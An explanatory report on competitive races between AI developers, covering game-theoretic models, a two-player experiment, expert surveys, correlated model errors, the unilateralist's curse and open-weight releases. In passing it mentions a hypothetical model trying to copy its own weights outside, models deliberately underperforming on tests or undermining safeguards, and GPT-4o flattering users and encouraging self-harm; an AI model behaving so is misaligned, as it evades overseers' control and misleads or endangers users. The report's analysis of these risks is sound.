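With five developers, even a 90% chance of losing everything would not make safe behaviour spread. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to beat all the safe ones. All developers in this race are equally able, so the effect comes from their number alone.

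The model represents regulation only as the chance that a developer is caught taking risks. In a short race this has very little effect, because a developer that is caught loses only a few rounds of income, which is trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues get the same result when the penalty lasts for many rounds. They don't model a regulator that could take the prize away, which would be a far stronger deterrent.

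In a long race, developers care mainly about their income in each round because the prize is so distant. Speed matters much less, being caught acting unsafely matters much more, and safe or conditionally safe behaviour usually prevails. The results for conditional safety are less reliable here, because the payoffs leave out the risk of disaster that a conditionally safe developer faces when it copies an unsafe rival.

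Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development socially preferable and warn that regulation could do harm. With *v* = 1.5, that would apply to any risk of disaster up to 33%. This conclusion depends on measuring social welfare as the average payoff of the developers only. Han and colleagues also try a version in which a disaster wipes out the rival's earnings too, and find that the thresholds for a short race don't change. But in this model, a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has little left to lose in a disaster. If disasters also harmed the public, the lower threshold would fall and the dilemma zone would widen.

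### Close rivals, laggards and luck

Two other models concern states racing for a dangerous military technology. They add luck and the option of waiting, and both additions change how much a rival's closeness matters.

In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the weaker of two states sometimes wins. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a lead in performance only improves the odds. If a state leads by *d*, it wins with probability

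1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes a race safer because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises as a race becomes more decisive, meaning less dependent on luck, when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided by pure luck, though risk also rises steeply in simulations with plausible values. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6 and safer when it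 is below. They expect races to be decisive when a technology builds on an existing one, and less so when nobody is sure what will work. A race to train a larger version of a familiar model would therefore probably be fairly decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, which fits AI better because the second-best developer usually releases its model as well. Suppose overall safety depends on the winner's precautions with weight *γ* and on the loser's with weight 1 − *γ*. Each state then has less reason to be cautious, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When states know nothing about capabilities, their equilibrium safety is multiplied by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, unless the original formula had already reached its maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and equal weights, that factor is 0.55, so each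 state takes little more than half the precautions it would otherwise have taken.

The paper illustrates the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. This shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but it is weak evidence for the model because the model is about how safely states build a technology, not how many weapons they build.

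*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A less powerful version is safer, and a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

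Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on what the trailing state would do. If enmity is moderate, or its technology is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits to deploy. The risk then rises if it catches up, because both states start deploying. But if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win with, the trailing state gambles on deploying early, and may push the leader into taking more risk too. The risk then falls if it catches up, because it can achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners who are neck and neck may not dare to cheat and runners far behind give up, but those a moderate distance behind can win only by taking a short cut.

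This partly contradicts the model with public knowledge, in which a larger lead always makes the leader safer. The results differ because the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can still win, and can cause a disaster while trying. AI developers who are three to ten months behind look more like capable laggards than hopeless ones. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also found that people took more risks when they were behind. But Stafford and colleagues' result requires high enmity, which is easier to imagine between hostile governments than between companies that can both make money.

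Stafford and colleagues also find that the number of states has no simple effect on risk. Among three states, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader, if enmity and the laggards' technology are both at middling levels. They still suspect that extra racers usually add risk, because each is less likely to win by waiting until the technology is safe.

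In the model, safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while the leader is ahead, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the less powerful version. If the risk is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they can.

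Suppose engineers reduce that risk from 25% to 15%. With the example's other values unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Each deployment is safer, but the states now deploy the most powerful version. This is risk compensation, the tendency to behave less cautiously when an activity becomes safer. Further safety improvements do reduce the chance of disaster, because the states are already deploying the most powerful version. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high.

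Something similar could happen with AI if better misuse filters led a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is harmful, but they suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial improvement until it is large enough to reduce overall risk. Their model leaves out the possible benefits of deploying a technology, so an improvement that raises risk may still be worthwhile.

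### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Most of these models have a finish line and a prize for crossing it first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, make a similar argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They see responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful itself. This problem can arise even in a race that never ends, as long as being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage.

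Consider two companies that can each be careful or careless. A company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so each company does better by being careless, however much the companies trust each other. Both therefore end up with 1, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. If the threat of lawsuits lowers *c* to 2, a company does better by being careful whenever *p* is above one half. If customers also reward a company that is careful alone, raising *b* to 0.5, that threshold falls to one third.

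Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation easier, one for each term in the inequality:

| Factor | Change in the inequality | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies are open about their plans and actions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Customers stay with a company that is careful alone |
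| Low advantage | *c* falls | Fines and lawsuits make carelessness less profitable |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Regulators penalise all careless companies |

The more rivals a company has, the less confident it can be that all of them will be careful, even if each is as trustworthy as before. Suppose one careless rival is enough to spoil the benefits of cooperation, and each rival is independently 90% likely to be careful. A company with one rival can be 90% confident that its rival will be careful. With four rivals, its confidence that all of them will be careful falls to 66%, and with nine, to 39%. If it needs to be at least 50% confident to be careful itself, it will be careful in a group of five companies but not in a group of ten.

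Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, because a company gains more from abandoning cooperation when doing so could put it in the lead. Each company then gains more from being careless and has more reason to expect carelessness from the other. OpenAI tried to address one such situation in 2018 by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

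The simplest race models leave out customers, courts and regulators, which keep safety from collapsing in many other industries. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid a race to the bottom mainly because selling unsafe drugs is costly. These forces are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Regulators need technical knowledge that is hard to get, and companies may move abroad to avoid strict rules.

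The value of being first is uncertain too. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that this advantage often outweighs the first mover's. If the same is true of AI, a developer loses little by taking longer over its tests. Askell and colleagues, who cite these studies, therefore present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases rather than a forecast.

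A collective action problem between companies can benefit other people. A price war hurts the companies but helps their customers, which is one reason competition law forbids agreements on prices. Cooperation on safety can be much narrower, since companies could agree on a minimum level of testing and still compete on everything else. But they would need to be able to tell whether the others were keeping the agreement. Companies can be careful to different degrees, and a company may underinvest in safety without deciding to.

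## What do experiments and expert surveys show about behaviour in a race?

Race models assume that people respond to rivals in particular ways. One of the few direct tests of this assumption is an online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. It uses the idea from Han and colleagues' model that cutting corners is faster but riskier.

### A two-company race for money

Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

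The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe more often raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk. Each player could see the other's past choices and progress.

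The maximum risk makes a large difference to what a player can expect to earn, in points, over a race of average length:

| Strategies | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, a player who must pick one strategy for the whole race does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the player does best by matching the rival, and both do far better if both are safe.

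### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results didn't support them. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was almost the same, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how they behaved in the race. To measure these attitudes, they first had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but this choice didn't predict behaviour in the race.

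The researchers added the 10% version after seeing these results. Participants chose Unsafe more often in it, 64.0% of the time, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages. But 69% of these participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics and allow for partners influencing each other.

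The more interesting findings come from analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned them in advance. The clearest pattern is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent did. In one regression, their odds of doing so were 2.4 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into about 70%.

Even this result depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that regression, the opponent's effect on players who had just chosen Safe themselves is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). This makes the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't refute the finding, because a pair's baseline could itself reflect copying in the first few rounds.

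The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, although the paper's title presents it as the main result. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

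### A model fitted afterwards

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe, which copies the opponent after a safe start, are the same as in Han and colleagues' model. The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move. Players again imitate strategies that earn more, with occasional random changes. A player whose strategy earns *f*₁ switches to one that earns *f*₂ with probability

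1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))),

where *β* is how strongly people respond to earnings.

If people respond strongly (*β* = 2), Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is below about 20%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe dominates between 20% and 60%, and Conditionally Safe dominates above 60%. Always Safe does badly at every level because an opponent can choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds has less than a 7% chance of losing everything.

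Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90% because it loses the race against an opponent who is always unsafe. It remains half a step behind, so it never faces the risk of a setback, and it earns about 17 points. A player who matched the opponent from the start could expect only 7. A real developer could not count on losing to protect it, since a rival's dangerous model could harm it too.

The model matches the data best when *β* is only 0.01. At that value, a player in the model has a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 points more, which is only slightly above chance. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing how people had played. The good fit shows that conditional strategies could produce the observed behaviour, but it isn't independent evidence that people used them.

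The experiment always had two players, so it tests how people respond to one rival but not whether they would behave worse with five. Because nobody played alone, it also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Unsafe paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even without a race to win.

Participants' risks also affected only themselves, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. If their choices could have hurt others, participants might have been more careful to avoid doing so, or less careful because they wouldn't bear the harm themselves. They were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, rather than AI developers, and they could earn a bonus of at most £5.

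### Experiments with more competitors

Economists have varied the number of competitors in contests unrelated to AI. In one laboratory experiment, participants chose how widely their possible results would spread. When more people competed for the same number of prizes, participants chose a wider spread, with a small chance of a very high result.

Suppose, for example, that each contestant can choose any gamble with an average result of 10 and no results below zero, and only the highest result wins. With two contestants, both spread their results evenly between 0 and 20 in equilibrium, so a result of 10 wins half the time. If five contestants all did this, a result of 10 would win only 6% of the time. With five, each contestant therefore accepts more poor results for a chance at a very high one. The equilibrium gamble reaches as high as 50, but half its results are below about 3.

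Fernández Domingos and Han review other tournament research that fits this pattern. In it, people often take more risk when they are less likely to win or when the winner takes more of the reward. The theory in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* predicts that adding contestants raises effort if very good luck is fairly common and lowers it if such luck is rare.

These contests support the idea that more rivals can encourage gambling, which the two-player race could not test. They are still limited evidence about AI safety, because a contestant whose gamble fails only loses the contest, while a developer that skips tests might win customers and leave others to suffer the damage.

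### Role-played AI races

Role-play exercises give players more realistic choices but give researchers much less control. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe a game they tested at over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players took roles such as president or company head, negotiated, and then chose public and secret actions. A facilitator decided what happened next, sometimes using random numbers. A game usually had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years.

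A later version had eight fixed roles: a president and a defence chief for both the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for both Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation divided its limited AI talent between research and products, and rolled one die per unit of talent to see whether a project succeeded.

In almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the value of further advances was unclear and earlier ones had proved risky or destabilising. Yet a good outcome for everyone often required cooperation on safety. Cooperation was easier if players started early or faced a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion.

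Role-play has some support as a way to predict decisions. In research that Avin and colleagues cite, groups acting out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position. But the design of their own game could itself produce a race, because they made talent scarce partly to create rivalry and assumed rapid technical progress. Many players also knew little about what the head of an AI laboratory does, and in the freer version the results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world.

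The game, now called *Intelligence Rising*, typically has four teams representing governments and AI companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The organisers can add Google or another company if more people come. But comparing large and small sessions wouldn't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because a bigger group changes the negotiations in other ways.

Another exercise suggests that players' beliefs about a race matter as well as the race itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants advised the US president during a crisis. The participants first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then said it had already built it and asked for government support.

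Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. All of them faced the same rival, so its presence alone did not determine how much caution they would give up. However, they were discussing a hypothetical crisis and their advice had no consequences for them.

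### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

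The experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

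The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Severity out of 5, no new efforts | Chance of catastrophe, no new efforts | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

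Competitive dynamics, here meaning a race in which developers or states hurry and become more likely to release unsafe systems, is level with the most severe risks. Its chance of catastrophe is lower than for three of the others, but its 95% confidence interval (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with theirs. The fall to 7% might mean experts consider racing fairly easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues didn't specify which measures companies and governments would take. They also note that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall.

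Racing was less prominent when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

These ratings are weaker evidence about a race than observed behaviour would be. Participants in an experiment face consequences for their choices, while experts face no penalty for giving a probability that is far too high or too low. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2030. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Only 163 of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues took part, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

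The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they saw one another's answers and many probably know the same theories. Han, who helped conceive the two-player experiment, was on the panel. The survey also described competition as increasing the risk of unsafe releases, so the experts judged how serious that problem is, not whether it exists. The survey had no question about whether ten developers would race more recklessly than three.

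## Why does risk grow with the number of developers even if none becomes less careful?

Ten developers can pose more total risk than three, even if each takes exactly the precautions it would take without rivals. More developers means more chances for something to go wrong, and a single mistaken release is enough to cause some harms.

### Independent failures

Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident in a given year, and these accidents are independent of one another. The probability that every developer avoids one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one accident is

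1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1%, the total risk is about 5% for five developers and 18% for twenty. To keep the total at 1%, twenty developers would each have to reduce their own risk to about 0.05%. A standard strict enough for one developer would therefore be much too loose for twenty.

Some developers may be less careful than others. If four developers each have a 1% risk and a fifth has a 10% risk, the combined risk is about 14%, most of it from the fifth.

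*n* is the number of chances for failure, not the number of companies. A single company that released twenty models, each with an independent 1% risk, would also have an 18% chance of at least one failure. New developers add to the risk when they build models that nobody else would have built, but much less when they only take over work from existing developers.

The formula also assumes that nobody learns from a near miss. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses the parts of an AI system rather than companies, calls the same formula naive for this reason. If developers caught one model competently trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer, they would probably watch all similar models more closely. A near miss at one company could likewise make others more careful, but only if they heard about it.

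### Shared errors

Developers' failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train on similar data with similar methods, and followers often distil the leaders' models. The table shows how this affects the overall risk from twenty developers who each have a 1% risk.

| Source of each developer's 1% risk | At least one fails | All twenty fail together | Average number of failures |
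|---|---|---|---|
| Its own separate flaws | 18% | Almost 0% | 0.2 |
| Half its own flaws, half one shared flaw | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| One shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |

When twenty developers share one flaw, failures are rarer but larger than when each has its own. The shared flaw is safer if a single failure would be a catastrophe, but separate flaws are better if society could cope with one failure by switching to the other nineteen models.

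Models from different developers seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

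Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Some of that agreement is reasonable, since some applicants suit a job badly by any standard, but the gap shows that the independence formula can be far off.

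*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about how correlated models are can change drastically with what researchers count as independence and with which models and questions they choose. For example, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two models could both choose it without having anything else in common. Wrong exam answers are also only indirect evidence about safety failures.

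Shared errors also matter for safety checks, because developers increasingly use models to check the work of other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues on code written by twelve models. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent. A developer that has a rival's model review its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

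### The unilateralist's curse

Mistaken releases, like accidents, become more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose several developers could each release a certain kind of model, and each wants to do so only if the release would benefit the world. If they judge this separately, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

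In their model, nobody knows an action's true value. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error that is zero on average, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose releasing an AI system has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer then releases the system only if its error is greater than 1, which has a 16% chance of happening. With five developers, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With twenty, it is 97%.

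The table gives the probability of release for other true values.

| True value of the release | 1 developer | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | Over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The curse is strongest for borderline decisions. A plainly terrible release, with a value of −3, remains unlikely even with twenty developers, because at least one of them would have to overestimate its value by three standard deviations. But the value of releasing a frontier model is very hard to estimate, and large errors make more decisions borderline.

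The developers in this model are not selfish, hurried or biased towards release. Real developers also profit from release, which makes it more likely, but they probably share some errors, which makes it less likely. If half the variance in their errors is common to all, the probability of release falls from 58% to 41% for five developers and from 97% to 65% for twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this before him but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

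### How to lift the curse, and whether to

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

One way to reduce this risk is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This is often impractical, and people can still disagree when they have all the facts. Sharing can also be dangerous when the decision is whether to reveal hazardous information.

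Another remedy is for each developer to allow for the curse in its own estimate. A developer's decision to release changes the outcome only if all the others decide against it, which suggests that the developer has been too optimistic. In an example where the true values of possible actions are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two developers should act only if their estimates exceed 0.54, and four only if theirs exceed 1. For a release with a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that at least one of four developers goes ahead from 50% to 9%. But it also blocks some good releases, lowering the probability from 99% to 77% for one with a true value of +0.5.

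The third is to let the group decide, whatever each agent believes privately. The agents can follow laws or customs that already settle the matter, or hold a majority vote. With a vote, five developers would go ahead with the release worth −1 only 3% of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974. They paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California.

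*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that informal discussions exaggerate the problem because they overlook the second remedy. In its example, 15 people could each publish a possibly dangerous paper, and each is right 75% of the time about whether it is harmful. If they all followed their own judgement, somebody would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they all considered what the others' silence implied, that would fall to about 43%, by the post's formula, but they would also fail to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. A majority vote would do better, erring in either direction less than 2% of the time.

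A more basic objection is that conformity would stop people from doing good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse can be real even if it has so far offset excessive caution.

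Whether the unilateralist's curse needs a remedy depends on what happens after the decision. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks institutions manage the curse well in many fields, but not for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas or new technologies, and gives future AI as a case that combines all three.

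Vetoes can also offset the curse. If a developer releases a model only when two reviewers with independent errors both approve, the probability that it makes the release worth −1 falls from 16% to 2.5%. The probability that at least one such developer makes it is 12% with five developers and 40% with twenty. But reviewers in the same company see the same evidence and hear the same arguments, so their errors would hardly be independent.

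Giving every developer a veto also lets a single misjudgment decide the outcome. Suppose a safety agreement has a true value of +1 and takes effect only if every developer signs. By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least one developer wrongly refuses is 58% with five developers and 97% with twenty. Adding developers therefore raises both the chance of a bad release and the chance that a unanimous agreement to prevent it will fail.

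### Releases that nobody can undo

A mistaken release does less damage if the developer can reverse it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

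Users can also switch off an open-weight model's filters or train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Most users couldn't make these changes to a large model themselves, but one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Zhipu, which publishes open-weight models, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. Training a model further on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident. And if a popular open-weight model has a flaw, the many products built on it may have it too,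 and the original developer can't make those products' makers install a correction.

A single open-weight release can make a level of AI ability available to anybody without safeguards, and other developers can't reverse this, however careful they are. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so that level isn't far below the frontier. Open-weight models may also make other developers' safeguards less effective because, as Bengio and colleagues note, attackers can study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

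Risk also builds up over time when releases are irreversible. If developers can withdraw their models, the risk at any moment depends mostly on the models they currently offer, but open-weight models remain available after release. If five developers each publish two open-weight models a year, there will be thirty after three years. If each model has an independent 1% chance of enabling a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 26%. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk can compound even if each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the standard for release should change.

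Some precautions still work after a model is published. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe successes with knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but an attempt with gpt-oss that didn't work. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it later, and nobody knows how well filtering would work for hacking, where attack and defence use the same skills.

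Developers can also open access gradually. Zhipu let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it over the internet, and published the weights last. This order gives a developer time to find problems before it publishes the weights, which it cannot undo. Open-weight models also have considerable benefits, including for safety research, so irreversibility is a reason for more care before release, but not necessarily for a ban.

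### Disagreement about which harms count

In the model of the curse, all agents share a goal and differ only in their estimates, but real developers also differ in what they are trying to prevent. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to say which severe risks they would find intolerable, and their answers vary.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Google DeepMind covered all four kinds of harm it looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that escapes human control or speeds up AI research. Cohere, a Canadian developer, explicitly rejected radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves. Most companies didn't explain what they had left out.

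Two companies may also agree that a harm matters but disagree about when to act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares how companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A company may also act on a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, but two months later the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

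Developers may also want different things from alignment training. OpenAI tracks whether models could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards. A developer with that concern has reason to make a model's honesty towards the developer's own staff a central aim of alignment. A developer that dismisses autonomy risks might be satisfied with a model that is useful and does what its users ask. Both developers could meet their own standards, but the second developer's model might help a user do something that the first developer's model would refuse.

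Developers disagree most deeply about whether extreme risks are real. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, has played down apocalyptic risks from AI, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He has been more worried that a few companies could use AI to influence what people think, including during elections. In September 2026 he described the American debate about AI safety as a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down, as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). Mistral signed the Seoul pledge, but it would be hard to get a company to pause over a danger its chief executive doesn't believe in.

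Companies have a commercial interest in making such statements, so the statements aren't neutral evidence of what they believe. Mistral would gain customers if its larger rivals slowed down and it didn't, just as those rivals might gain from rules that are costly for small companies to follow. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company sincerely disagrees about risk or is responding to competitive pressure.

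A larger and more varied group of developers is more likely to include one that ignores a given harm. If each developer had an independent 20% chance of ignoring it, the chance that at least one did would be 67% with five developers and 99% with twenty. All of them could still be following the standard as they understood it.

### Harms that need more than a model

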